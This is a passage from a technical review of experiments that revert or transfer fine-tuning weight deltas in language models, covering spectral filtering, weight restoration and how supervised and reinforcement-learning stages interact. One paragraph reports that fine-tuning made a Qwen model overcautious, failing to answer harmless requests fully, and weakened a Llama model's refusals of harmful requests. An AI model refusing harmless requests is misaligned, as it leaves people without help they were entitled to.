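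Studies also differ in which weights they count as "attention". Panigrahi and colleagues' masks concentrated on the value weights, and Liao and colleagues grouped the value weights with the output weights, whereas Weight Patching leaves out a head's key and value weights. Its low scores for heads are therefore weak evidence that attention as a whole contributes little.

The task probably matters too. Naming a particular co-star requires specific content, while answering in capital letters requires the model to notice an instruction and keep following it. Nief and colleagues come closest to separating these demands, by comparing two models that had learned the same style of sentence but not the same facts. They found that different parts of the model were responsible for the task and for the fact. This suggests that a single fine-tuning run can change attention and the MLPs for different reasons,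 and that scores on a benchmark requiring both changes will drop when either is reverted.

The choice of score can also affect which components seem important. Sun and colleagues scored components using an internal direction in the middle-to-late layers. Components after that layer can't affect it, so they needed a separate measure. Nief and colleagues scored the next token, which late MLPs influence directly. Given these scores, it is not surprising that one study emphasises early neurons and the other late ones, even before considering the difference between instructions and facts.

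These differences could explain most of the disagreement, but no study varies the task while keeping both the edit and the score fixed. A direct test would fine-tune one model on new facts and a new output format together. It would then retain and revert the QK, VO and MLP deltas separately, and score both abilities by the probability of the correct tokens. If the facts depended mainly on the MLPs and the format on attention, the task would be a cause of the disagreement. If the deltas ranked in the same order of importance for both abilities, the disagreement would be due more to the studies' methods.

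## Why gains remain on some tasks and vanish on others

Reverting part of a delta rarely affects every benchmark in the same way. One gain may disappear while another stays. Some scores rise, because fine-tuning often damages abilities the base model had. Telling these cases apart requires the base model's score as well as the tuned model's.

### Four outcomes on a benchmark

In this invented example, an experimenter fine-tunes a model on medical questions, reverts some of the MLP updates, and runs four benchmarks.

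| Benchmark | Base | Tuned | After removal | Removal cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | 55% | 75% | 56% | 19 |
| Reading comprehension | 60% | 80% | 79% | 1 |
| Trivia | 50% | 58% | 64% | −6 |
| School mathematics | 85% | 40% | 80% | −40 |

- **Medical questions: the gain vanishes.** The reversion removes 19 of the 20 points that fine-tuning added. The other scores stay high, so general damage to the model is an unlikely cause, and the gain probably depends on the reverted weights.
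- **Reading comprehension: the gain stays.** The rest of the delta is enough for 19 of the 20 points. The table doesn't show why.
- **Trivia: the score rises above the tuned model's.** The remaining updates add 14 points to the base score, and the reverted ones were cancelling 6 of them.
- **School mathematics: a damaged ability returns.** Fine-tuning cost the model 45 points, and the reversion brings back 40 of them, or 89% of the damage.

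Scores on trivia and mathematics both rise after the reversion, and only comparing them with the base scores shows that tuning had helped with one and harmed the other. Averaging the benchmarks would hide most of these differences. The mean rises from 63% to 70% after the reversion, although the model has lost nearly everything it learned about medicine.

Supervised fine-tuning tends to damage a model's other abilities more than reinforcement learning does, so there is more for a reversion to repair. In Xu and colleagues' *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), supervised training on mathematics lowered scores on six general benchmarks by 4 to 8 points on average, while reinforcement learning left them almost unchanged.

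### Explaining a gain that stays

A gain can survive removal for at least four reasons, and each predicts a different result in a further test.

| Explanation | Further test | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| The benchmark is saturated | Measure margins, or use harder questions | Margins shrink or hard questions fail, although accuracy held |
| Other updates supply the same gain | Retain the removed part alone | It recovers much of the gain by itself |
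| The gain was mostly answer format | Grade leniently, or show the base model worked examples | The base score rises close to the tuned score |
| The base model could already do the task | Sample the base model many times on the questions that tuning fixed | It solves most of them within a modest number of attempts |

More than one explanation can be right at once. In the CLIP chart model, reverting the VO updates lowered the margins but not accuracy, and those updates alone could supply most of the gain.

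A gain could be easy to preserve if fine-tuning only had to teach the model a format, such as boxing its answers, or to prefer a solution it already found one time in four. Many different parts of the delta might then be enough to produce the gain. This inference is plausible, but the studies below test only its premise, that some gains come from format or existing ability.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) compares strict and lenient grading and attributes most of the gain from a short training run to formatting. After 2,000 more steps, lenient accuracy also rose, from 30.0% to 40.8%, so longer training improved the reasoning too.

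Whether fine-tuning produces a gain that could be removed can depend on the prompt as much as on the grader. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) found that base models beat their instruction-tuned versions on GSM8K when the prompt contained no worked examples, by as much as 32.67% for Llama3-70B. The tuned models matched or overtook the base models only when the prompt included examples.

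Some gains from instruction tuning remain even with better prompting of the base model. *ListQA* (2026) tests factual questions whose answers are lists, and gives the base models a few examples to show the expected format. Instruction tuning still improved the answers substantially, but their format only slightly.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* examined 29 GSM8K problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong with greedy decoding before reinforcement learning but solved afterward. The base model solved all 29 within 64 sampled attempts. It was right on 23.5% of single attempts, too often to be guessing numbers, so training had made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

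### Restoring weights after training on factual questions

*Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed evidence that removal can raise a score. The researchers fine-tuned Llama models to answer short questions about facts from Wikipedia, then restored some of the weights to their values before fine-tuning and tested the models again.

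The researchers first sorted the training facts into five groups by how well the base model knew them. They measured this by having the model complete several differently worded sentences about each fact, ten times each, and counting the share of correct completions. They then fine-tuned separate models on facts from each group, using anywhere from 60 examples to the whole group. The test score is the average accuracy over questions from all five groups, so well-known and unknown facts count equally.

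Accuracy generally peaked at 240 training examples, and more data often made the models worse. To find out why, Ye and colleagues ranked the weights of LLaMA-3-8B by how much fine-tuning had changed them and restored the most changed ones first, in steps from 1% to 60% of all weights. In the table, "restorable" is the largest share they tried that did not lower the score, and "best gain" is the largest improvement at any share, in percentage points.

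| Base model's success on the training facts | 240 examples: tuned score | Best gain | Restorable | 1,920 examples: tuned score | Best gain | Restorable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 55.3% | 4.4 | 40% | 45.0% | 10.5 | 40% |
| Up to 25% | 58.0% | 1.9 | 20% | 52.4% | 5.9 | 20% |
| 25–50% | 59.3% | 1.1 | 20% | 58.8% | 3.4 | 40% |
| 50–75% | 59.1% | 0.8 | 20% | 57.7% | 2.3 | 20% |
| Over 75% | 54.0% | 0.7 | 10% | 55.2% | 3.4 | 40% |

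Restoring 40% of the weights raised the score by 10.48 points in the model trained on 1,920 facts that the base model never got right. In the model trained on the 1,920 best-known facts, the largest improvement was 3.44 points, after restoring 20%. Ye and colleagues conclude that larger datasets and less familiar facts cause more unnecessary changes.

The evidence that dataset size matters is strong, since restoration helped more with 1,920 examples than with 240 in every group. The evidence on prior knowledge is mixed. Models trained on completely unknown facts gained the most at both sizes, but the restorable share doesn't fall steadily as the facts become more familiar. With 1,920 examples, three of the models improved even after 40% of their weights were restored, while the other two fell to 22.1% and 6.9%.

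Much of the improvement probably comes from recovering old knowledge that fine-tuning had disrupted. After training on 1,920 unknown facts, the model correctly answered 83% of the questions about the best-known facts, compared with 93% for the model trained on best-known facts. It answered under 2% of the test questions about unknown facts, so training had made it less accurate on old knowledge while teaching it almost nothing that carried over to new questions. Restoration also raised this model's scores by up to 5.1 points on topics absent from the training data.

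Ye and colleagues also write that up to 90% of the parameter updates do not contribute to knowledge. This figure is a share of the total change, not the number of weights. The 20% of weights that changed most account for about 92% of the total. The figure may overstate how much of the delta is dispensable, because they rank weights by their "rate" of change. If the rate is relative to the original value, a weight that moves from 0.0001 to 0.0011 has changed by 1,000%, while one that moves from 0.50 to 0.51 has changed by 2%, even though its absolute change is ten times as large. Weights that began near zero would then dominate the total.

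Scaling down the whole delta restored general accuracy in Xu and colleagues' supervised models, so any edit that shrinks the delta might have helped here too. The improvement therefore does not show that the most changed weights were especially harmful.

With 60% of the weights restored, all ten models scored below 4%. They can't have lost the facts themselves, because a fifth of the score comes from questions about facts that the base model usually completes correctly. Models trained on other tasks failed in the same way:

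| Weights restored | News summaries (ROUGE-1) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 57.7% |
| 10% | 42.6 | 59.6% |
| 20% | 41.3 | 58.7% |
| 40% | 15.6 | 0% |
| 60% | 0 | 0% |

ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary. Even a rambling summary would normally share a few common words, so a score of zero suggests that the edit broke the model.

### Keeping only the strongest directions of the delta

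Ye and colleagues chose individual weights to restore. In *Spectral Unforgetting* (May 2026), Abro and Tahir instead split each matrix's delta into its singular directions and reverted the weak ones. They assume that a delta combines a few strong patterns needed for fine-tuning with a lot of random drift from noisy training steps, and that the drift causes most of the damage to other abilities.

Their filter, DG-Hard, works on one matrix at a time:

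1. Subtract the base matrix from the tuned one and split the difference into its singular directions.
2. Estimate the noise level from the median strength of these directions. The median is a good guide if most directions are noise.
3. Keep every direction whose strength exceeds a cutoff, which for a square matrix is about 2.86 times the median.
4. Add the kept directions to the base matrix.

The filter's cutoff comes from random-matrix theory. If an n × n matrix contains only independent noise with standard deviation s, its largest singular value is close to 2s√n. The cutoff is slightly higher, at about 2.31s√n, because this value minimises the expected error when reconstructing a simple pattern from a noisy matrix. In one MLP matrix of a Llama model, only 30 of 3,072 directions passed the filter.

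Abro and Tahir fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on seven tasks each, then tested every fine-tuned model on the task it was trained on and nine other benchmarks. The results include all four outcomes. In the table, MedQA contains medical exam questions, ReClor contains logical reasoning questions, and BoolQ contains yes-or-no reading questions.

| Model and training task | Benchmark | Base | Tuned | Filtered |
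|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MedQA | MedQA | 63.1% | 75.3% | 75.5% |
| Qwen, MedQA | GSM8K | 93.0% | 1.1% | 81.6% |
| Qwen, MedQA | MATH500 | 53.2% | 26.4% | 60.0% |
| Qwen, BoolQ | MMLU | 60.4% | 77.3% | 80.5% |
| Llama, ReClor | ReClor | 48.6% | 68.0% | 60.4% |
| Llama, ReClor | TriviaQA | 33.6% | 48.6% | 45.7% |
| Llama, ReClor | MMLU | 34.7% | 43.9% | 33.9% |

In the Qwen model trained on MedQA, the filter kept the whole medical gain and reversed most of the loss in school mathematics. On the harder MATH500 problems, the filtered model scored higher than the base model. In the Llama model trained on ReClor, the same kind of edit kept 80% of the gain on TriviaQA but none of the gain on MMLU.

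Abro and Tahir report that the filtered models kept 97% of their performance on the target tasks, but that figure includes what the base model could already do. The share of the fine-tuning gain that remained varied much more. Among the 13 models whose target score had risen by at least five points, it ranged from 56% to 102%. Four of the Qwen models kept at least 99% of their gain, while the Llama models trained on StrategyQA and ReClor kept 56% and 61%, respectively.

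On the other benchmarks, fine-tuning had lowered 30 scores by at least three points and raised 55. The filter reversed 81% of the damage on average and kept 73% of the incidental gains. Halving the whole delta reversed 76% of the damage but kept only 56% of the gains. Abro and Tahir compared the two methods on two models with about half of the delta's norm left in each case. The filter still gave a better balance of repair and preservation, so its advantage doesn't come only from how much of the delta remains.

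The damage also seems to come mainly from the MLP updates, at least in one case. Training Qwen on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, had lowered its GSM8K score from 93.0% to 57.1%. Filtering only the MLP matrices raised it to 89.2%, while filtering only the attention matrices left it at 58.5%. Accuracy on WinoGrande stayed at about 89% after either edit.

The discarded directions are less clearly noise. Removing them erased the ReClor model's entire nine-point gain on MMLU and 39% of its gain on the target task, which removing noise should not do. Some of these weak directions must have carried useful changes that were spread too thinly to pass the cutoff. Abro and Tahir acknowledge that the filter can fail when the useful part of a delta is spread out in this way.

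Some of the largest score changes seem to come from changes in answer format. Training Qwen on BoolQ raised its score on IFEval, the instruction-following test, from 34.6% to 74.4%, although yes-or-no questions are unlikely to teach a model to follow elaborate instructions. A GSM8K score of 1.1% after training on multiple-choice medical questions could mean the model had started answering with a letter instead of a number. Grading the tuned model's answers leniently would show how much mathematical ability it had lost.

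The filter also restored some safety behaviour. Training Llama on WinoGrande had lowered the share of harmful requests it refused from 88.0% to 75.5%, and the filter brought it back to 84.0%. Training Qwen on WikiQA, a question-answering dataset, had made it overcautious, raising the share of harmless requests it failed to answer fully from 2.8% to 15.6%. The filter lowered this to 4.0%. Each model was trained only once, so it is uncertain how closely another run would match these figures.

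### Tasks that only the base or only the tuned model solves

A tuned model can score higher on a benchmark than its base model even if it can no longer solve some tasks that the base model could. To separate these changes, Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, compared 14 pairs of base and tuned models with 3 to 35 billion weights. They gave each model 128 attempts at every task in three tool-use benchmarks. BFCL tests sequences of function calls, WebShop simulates online shopping, and ACEBench covers a broader mix of tasks. The tuned models' developers don't fully disclose their training methods, which may combine supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

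The base models needed suitable prompts for a meaningful comparison. Oh and colleagues gave them a plain description of the tools and a simple format for calling them, but no solved examples. On BFCL, this raised the average share of tasks that eight base models solved within 32 attempts from 15% to 49%. Six of the eight had solved none with ordinary prompts, so using those prompts would have made all of their tuned versions' success look like a result of fine-tuning.

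Coverage is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once. If B is the share that only the base model solves and T the share that only the tuned model solves, then

B − T = base coverage − tuned coverage.

Coverage also limits both shares. T can't exceed the share of tasks that the base model never solves, and B can't exceed the share that the tuned model never solves. The ranges below follow from Oh and colleagues' coverage figures.

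| Model and benchmark | Base coverage | Tuned coverage | Only base solves | Only tuned solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B, WebShop | 87.6% | 56.0% | 31.6–44.0% | 0–12.4% |
| Gemma-4-31B, BFCL | 90.5% | 83.5% | 7.0–16.5% | 0–9.5% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, BFCL | 87.0% | 86.5% | 0.5–13.5% | 0–13.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, BFCL | 63.5% | 84.5% | 0–15.5% | 21.0–36.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BFCL | 22.0% | 60.0% | 0–22.0% | 38.0–60.0% |

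On WebShop, the tuned Gemma-4-31B solved 26% of the tasks on every attempt, while its base model solved none that consistently. But the tuned model also failed 44% of the tasks on every attempt, compared with 12.4% for the base. So on at least 31.6% of the tasks, the base model succeeded at least once and the tuned model never did. However, a base model that succeeds on one attempt in a hundred is of little use unless something can pick out the right answer.

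The effect of tuning depended heavily on model size. Taken together, the largest models from each family lost more tasks than they gained, while the smallest had a net gain. Oh and colleagues think tuning mainly gives small models basic skills they lack, such as writing a well-formed tool call. The base model may therefore fail some of the tasks that only the tuned model solves because it could not produce the required format, even with help.

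The "tax" in the paper's title measures how much less a tuned model benefits from further attempts. In its raw form, with K = 128 attempts, it is

K × [(C_base − C_tuned) − (M_base − M_tuned)],

where C is coverage after K attempts and M is the average coverage over budgets of 1 to K attempts. It can be positive because the tuned model solves fewer tasks in the end, or because it solves the same tasks sooner. On BFCL, the raw tax is about 8 for both Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-4B, but coverage fell by 7 points in the first and rose by 21 in the second. A positive tax therefore doesn't show that tuning destroyed an ability, and the coverage figures are more useful for deciding what to test after a removal.

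Tasks that only the tuned model solves are the best place to look for gains that the base model's ability can't explain. Tasks that only the base model solves could show whether part of the delta suppresses an ability. If reverting a module lets the tuned model solve those tasks, that module's update helped cause the failures.

### New abilities and redirected ones

The idea that fine-tuning mostly redirects existing abilities is older than these experiments. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on artificial tasks so they would know exactly what each model had learned. One model learned to count letters in a string, mostly the letter a. They then fine-tuned it to count b, using strings that often had exactly one more b than a. The model could get these right by counting a as before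 and adding one.

Fine-tuning with a low learning rate apparently added a small "wrapper", as Jain and colleagues call it, around the model's old ability to count a. Deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored that ability and made the model worse at counting b. Deletion also erases whatever those neurons held from pretraining, but that loss can't explain why the old ability improved. In a removal test, removing a wrapper like this would both undo the new gain and restore the old ability.

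Models that write short children's stories showed similar signs. They were first trained to avoid plot twists, then trained to write them again. At the start of this retraining, two of the models wrote twists in 12% of their stories, the same as a control model that had never seen any. After 30 training steps, the two models wrote twists in 56% and 44% of their stories, and the control did so in 31%. The ability to write twists had probably survived, although the models were small and the counting task made it easy to reuse an old skill. A higher learning rate could also change the underlying computation, so these experiments do not show that fine-tuning always leaves it unchanged.

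Another way to see what reinforcement learning contributes is to sample answers from models before and after training. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 released models with their starting models on physics and mathematics problems. Most of the gain came from finishing an answer within the token limit, or from being right more often on problems that the starting model could also solve. Problems that only the trained model solved were rare, even though the test could overcount them because the starting model had only eight attempts. A model with a 10% chance of solving a problem fails all eight attempts 43% of the time.

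Other experiments have found abilities that are harder to explain as redirection. In *AuXSpec* (2026), a model learned to write formal specifications of what a program should do, first through supervised fine-tuning and then through reinforcement learning. Within 256 attempts at each of 300 problems, the two versions compared as follows:

| Solved by | Problems |
|---|---|
| Both versions | 256 |
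| Only the version after reinforcement learning | 33 |
| Only the supervised version | 1 |
| Neither version | 10 |

No number of failures proves that a model can't solve a problem. If it fails n times in a row, its chance of success per attempt could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 256 failures, this is about 1.2%. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) reports a test with more attempts, on an artificial task. The pretrained model had practically no success on the hardest problems even with 1,024 attempts, but after reinforcement learning it solved them reliably within 16.

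Whether training creates an ability may depend on what the model could do beforehand. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) distinguishes a model that sometimes produces a complete solution from one that knows the steps but almost never combines them. In its experiments, reinforcement learning helped only when the model already reached some full solutions. Teaching a model to combine the steps before reinforcement learning made large gains possible. Many of the conflicting results could therefore come from studies starting with different models. Training would mostly make an already capable model more reliable, while it could lead a less capable one to combine familiar steps into solutions it had practically never produced.

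A partial reversion would be especially informative on the 33 problems in *AuXSpec*. The supervised version failed each of them 256 times, so if the partially reverted model still solved them, the updates left in place would have to be the reason.

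## Removing one stage from a model trained in several

Many language models go through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. Testing the checkpoint saved after each stage shows when a score rose, but it doesn't show whether the second stage's changes would work without the first stage's. To find that out, an experimenter has to subtract the first stage's weight changes from the final model, which creates a model that no training run produced.

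### What remains after subtracting the first stage

With stage deltas Δ1 and Δ2, the final weights are θ2 = θ0 + Δ1 + Δ2, so subtracting the first stage's delta leaves

θ2 − Δ1 = θ0 + Δ2.

Removing the first stage is therefore the same as keeping only the second. The second stage's updates were computed on weights that included Δ1, so the new model combines those updates with weights they were not trained with.

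Suppose a base model scores 20%, then 50% after the first stage and 60% after the second. To measure the interaction between the stages, we only need to build and score one more model, θ0 + Δ2, which adds the second stage's weight changes directly to the base model.

| Score of θ0 + Δ2 | Gain from Δ2 without Δ1 | Interaction | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 | 0 | Δ2 adds the same 10 points with or without Δ1 |
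| 20% | 0 | +10 | The second stage's gain needs both deltas |
| 55% | 35 | −25 | Δ2 can replace most of what Δ1 supplies |

Any gain that θ0 + Δ2 keeps must come from Δ2 working with the base weights. A lost gain is harder to explain. In the second row, removing the first stage lowers the score by 40 points. The first stage added 30 of those by itself, and the other 10 appeared only when both deltas were present. A mismatch between Δ2 and the base weights could produce the same score.

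The second stage may also have corrected the first. Suppose the first stage moves a weight from 0.50 to 0.60 and the second moves it back to 0.57, so its entry in Δ2 is −0.03. Without the first stage's change, that correction lowers the weight to 0.47, which is farther from both trained values than the original 0.50.

Even if a gain survives removing Δ1, that doesn't show the second stage could have produced it alone. GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every answer fails, the scores are equal and the model learns nothing from that question. With a 1% success rate and eight answers per question, all eight fail 92% of the time. At a 30% success rate, this falls to 6%. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model that couldn't learn from reinforcement learning until a short supervised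 pass over a few hundred examples made some of its attempts succeed. Without Δ1, such a run would have produced almost no Δ2, even if the finished Δ2 works when added to the base model.

### How large each stage's delta is

Reinforcement-learning deltas are usually much smaller than the supervised deltas before them. *GRRR* (Qi, Tang and Zhu, 2026) measured both in released models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. The delta from the stage after supervised fine-tuning was 0.004 to 0.17 times the size of the two stages' combined delta. The table gives each delta's norm as a percentage of the norm of the weights it changed, and average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

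| Model | Supervised delta | Later delta | Base score | After supervised | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-Reasoner-8B | 29.0% | 0.2% | 21.2% | 60.4% | 71.7% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 24.8% | 0.2% | 7.3% | 61.1% | 68.2% |
| MiMo-7B | 18.9% | 0.3% | 9.6% | 65.6% | 69.1% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 3.0% | 0.2% | 4.6% | 22.1% | 25.5% |
| Eurus-2-7B | 2.4% | 0.1% | 35.8% | 35.0% | 44.2% |

The later stage was reinforcement learning in every case, and OLMo's also included training on pairs of better and worse answers. In Klear-Reasoner, the delta from supervised fine-tuning was 145 times as large as the one from reinforcement learning but raised the score only 3.5 times as much. In Eurus-2, supervised fine-tuning moved the weights 24 times as far as reinforcement learning did, but the whole gain appeared only after reinforcement learning.

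One reason is that the norm measures all changes to the weights, whether or not they affect the benchmark. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce every token of its example answers, including incidental wording, while reinforcement learning updates it based only on differences in reward.

A language model builds on its own output, so a small change to its first few words can alter everything that follows. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) tests this on MATH500 by having one model continue an opening written by another.

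| Model that wrote the opening | Model that continued | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 41.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning | 75.1% |
| Reinforcement learning | Base | 77.7% |
| Base | Reinforcement learning | 43.7% |

The trained model wrote "Okay" after the first blank line in 99% of its answers, and forcing the base model to do the same also raised its score to 77.7%. Removing the reinforcement-learning delta from the trained model would lower its score by 33 points, although the base model can do the rest of the reasoning once it has the right opening.

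The training method alone doesn't determine a delta's size. Qi and colleagues point to two versions of Qwen3-14B, one trained by supervised fine-tuning and the other by reinforcement learning, with matched data and computation. Both deltas were about 8% of the size of the weights, and the parts the researchers compared had a cosine similarity of 0.98. But the deltas would also look nearly identical if both models had started from a checkpoint other than the one subtracted, because both deltas would include the difference between the two checkpoints. The starting checkpoint is worth checking because the four other runs that applied reinforcement learning for mathematics directly to a base model changed the weights by only 0.1% to 0.5%.

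### Restoring singular values and singular vectors

Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, undid parts of each stage separately. They trained LLaMA-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen-2.5-7B on a card game in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. In training, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10. In a shifted version, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, to test whether the models had learned more than the training rule.

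During supervised fine-tuning, accuracy under the trained rule kept rising, but accuracy under the shifted rule peaked early and then declined. Reinforcement learning recovered some of the lost accuracy. To find out which weight changes were responsible, Jin and colleagues factorised each query, key, value and MLP matrix into singular values (the strengths of its patterns) and singular vectors (their directions). They restored only the singular values or only the singular vectors to an earlier state.

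For reinforcement learning, the earlier state was the model at the end of supervised fine-tuning. For supervised fine-tuning, it was the checkpoint with the best shifted-rule accuracy (number 140 of 1,100 for LLaMA and 120 of 800 for Qwen), not the base model, so the supervised results cover only the part of that stage after this checkpoint.

| Restored | Stage | Model | Trained rule | Shifted rule |
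|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values | Either | Both | Negligible change | Negligible change |
| Singular vectors | Supervised | LLaMA | Large drop over the first 30 layers | Recovery from the first 10 and last 5 layers |
| Singular vectors | Supervised | Qwen | Large drop over the first 15 layers | Little change |
| Singular vectors | Reinforcement learning | LLaMA | Drop | Drop, uneven in layers 15–25 |
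| Singular vectors | Reinforcement learning | Qwen | Little change | Little change, with some variation in layers 15–25 |

In LLaMA, the later supervised changes improved performance on the trained rule but damaged it on the shifted rule, so undoing them lowered the first score and raised the second. Undoing the reinforcement-learning changes lowered both scores. Both edits affected Qwen's shifted-rule accuracy much less.

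Jin and colleagues restored the singular vectors and the singular values separately, and they conclude that rotations of the vectors matter far more than changes in the values. But the values hardly changed in either stage, so restoring the old vectors and keeping the new values almost rebuilds the old matrix, which amounts to an ordinary reversion. Restoring only the values leaves the tuned matrix nearly unchanged. The difference between the two results mostly reflects how much of the delta each edit removes.

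In a related test, Qi and colleagues removed the part of each stage's delta that, to a first approximation, changes the base matrix's singular values, and compared this with removing a random part of the same size. For 24 of the 25 stages that had improved the score, the edited model scored within 4.3 points of the full one. For most stages this is weak evidence, because the removed part made up about 1% or less of the delta's squared norm. In the supervised stage of Klear-Reasoner it made up 15%, and removing it lowered the score by 4.3 points, while removing a random part of the same size lowered it by 15.2.

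DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the reasoning model from which Shao and Wu moved single modules, was the exception. Removing the changes in its singular values lowered its score from 49.2% to 28.9%, while removing a random part of equal size lowered it to 44.2%. The edited model used the word "Wait" 172 times per answer instead of 46, and often kept changing direction without reaching an answer. Changes in singular values can therefore matter when they are large.

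The two stages' rotations were nearly at right angles, with cosine similarities below 0.01 in absolute value. In 6 of 12 cases the later stage reversed the supervised rotation slightly more than chance would predict, which fits the idea that reinforcement learning corrects some of the earlier changes. Because the overlap was so small, corrections like the one in the 0.57 example probably make up little of a typical second-stage delta, although changes to a few weights could still matter.

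### How the order of stages changes the outcome

Adding two finished deltas in either order gives the same weights. The order of training still matters, because the delta from each stage depends on the weights that stage started from.

In MiMo-7B, the gain from reinforcement learning depended heavily on the model it started from. Reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning raised the score by 3.5 points, from 65.6% to 69.1%. In a separate run that started from the base model, it raised the score by 40.1 points, from 9.6% to 49.7%. Neither gain is the contribution of reinforcement learning in general. Reinforcement learning from a base model can also only work if that model is good enough. In Jin and colleagues' card game, reinforcement learning without a supervised stage barely converged.

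A stage can even help from one starting point and do harm from another. *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (Acikgoz, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes using on-policy distillation to train a student, Qwen3-4B-Base, with feedback from a larger teacher, Qwen3-14B. Distillation raised the student's average accuracy on seven mathematics and science benchmarks from 18.9% to 29.2%. When the student had first gone through reinforcement learning, distillation from the same teacher lowered its average from 38.5% to 28.4%.

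Reversing the sequence gave a much better model. Students that were distilled first and then trained with reinforcement learning reached 38.5% to 43.1% accuracy. Students that began with supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's solutions instead of distillation reached only 33.4% to 36.8%, although both groups had similar accuracy when reinforcement learning started. The comparison between the two orders isn't perfectly matched, because the preparatory stages used different prompts from the final ones. Even so, a stage's immediate effect on the score was a poor guide to how much it helped the next stage.

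The effect of a stage can also depend on how long the previous stage ran. Jin and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to 16 supervised checkpoints of Qwen. Starting from checkpoint 800, it raised accuracy on problems with shifted rules from 14.1% to 19.7%, but starting from checkpoint 1,600, it lowered accuracy from 12.8% to 9.8%. The test had only 234 problems, so these changes amount to 13 and 7 answers.

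Part of a later stage's measured gain may come from repairing damage done by an earlier one. In a broader experiment on Qwen-2.5-7B, supervised fine-tuning on reasoning problems lowered the average on six benchmarks outside the training domain from 55.3% to 51.1%, and reinforcement learning brought it back to 54.6%. Reinforcement learning added 3.5 points relative to the supervised checkpoint, but this only recovered part of what supervised fine-tuning had lost.

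### Moving a delta to another base model

If a gain comes from a delta, it should also appear when the delta is added to a different but compatible base. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) tested this with two versions of Llama 8B in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*. They subtracted the Llama 3.0 base from its instruction-tuned version and added the resulting delta to the Llama 3.1 base without further training. They then did the same with the Llama 3.1 delta and the Llama 3.0 base. The table gives the gain from each delta in percentage points.

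| Benchmark | 3.0 delta on 3.0 | 3.0 delta on 3.1 | 3.1 delta on 3.1 | 3.1 delta on 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 25.5 | 23.2 | 29.9 | 27.2 |
| MATH | 11.5 | 10.6 | 31.0 | 27.4 |
| IFEval | 42.1 | 46.9 | 44.1 | 42.1 |
| GPQA | 9.2 | 10.7 | 9.4 | 3.6 |
| MMLU | −1.8 | −1.7 | 6.1 | 3.3 |

The clearest result is on MATH, a set of competition problems. The two base models scored about the same, 17.3% and 19.3%, but the 3.1 delta raised the score 2.4 times as much as the 3.0 delta did on the 3.0 base, and 2.9 times as much on the 3.1 base. The gain therefore depended mainly on which delta was added. This was less true on GPQA and MMLU, where only 38% and 54% of the 3.1 delta's gains carried over to the 3.0 base.

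Deltas fail to transfer between models that differ too much. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned five pretraining checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B on the same mathematics data and exchanged their deltas. Adding the fourth checkpoint's delta to the fifth raised GSM8K accuracy from 65.5% to 77.1%, slightly above the 75.5% from fine-tuning the fifth directly. Adding the first checkpoint's delta lowered the fifth's accuracy to 19.6%. The fifth checkpoint's delta left the first at 11.9%, about where it had started, although direct fine-tuning raised it to 45.1%.

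This last result suggests that θ0 + Δ2 may also work poorly, since it too moves a delta back to an earlier and usually weaker model. Δ2 was trained from θ0 + Δ1, which differs from θ0 by Δ1. In Klear-Reasoner, Δ1 was 29% of the size of the weights.

Lin and colleagues also took deltas from different stages of Tülu 3, a family of models built on Llama 3.1, and added them to the Llama 3.0 base. The final reinforcement-learning stage had raised GSM8K accuracy by 3.8 points on Llama 3.1, and it raised it by 4.0 points on Llama 3.0. But each delta was the full difference between the Llama 3.1 base and the model at the end of a stage, so it also included the changes from every earlier stage. The result shows that the final stage's gain can transfer to a different base when the earlier stages' changes are transferred too.

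### The missing direct test

No published experiment appears to have subtracted a supervised stage from a model that later went through reinforcement learning, or added only the later stage's delta to the original base. When Qi and colleagues edit a stage, they always start from the checkpoint where that stage began.

Zbeeb, Hammoud and Ghanem (2025), in *Reasoning Vectors*, come closest. They subtracted the weights of a supervised Qwen2.5 model from those of one trained with GRPO and added the difference to Qwen2.5-Instruct. GSM8K accuracy rose from 45.1% to 47.7% at 1.5 billion weights and from 55.3% to 58.9% at 7 billion. These gains are small and come from single runs, and the target was not θ0 because it had already been instruction-tuned.

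The paper is also unclear about what the difference contains. It first describes the two source models as separate runs from the same initial weights, in which case adding the difference also subtracts a supervised delta. Later it describes the GRPO model as further trained, which would suggest the difference is Δ2 alone.

Subtracting the difference from the 1.5B target lowered accuracy to 33.4%. Zbeeb and colleagues call the effects of adding and subtracting symmetric, but the drop was more than four times the gain. The target had never contained this difference, so subtracting it is negation, not removal. They did not subtract a random vector of the same size for comparison, so general damage to the model could explain the drop.

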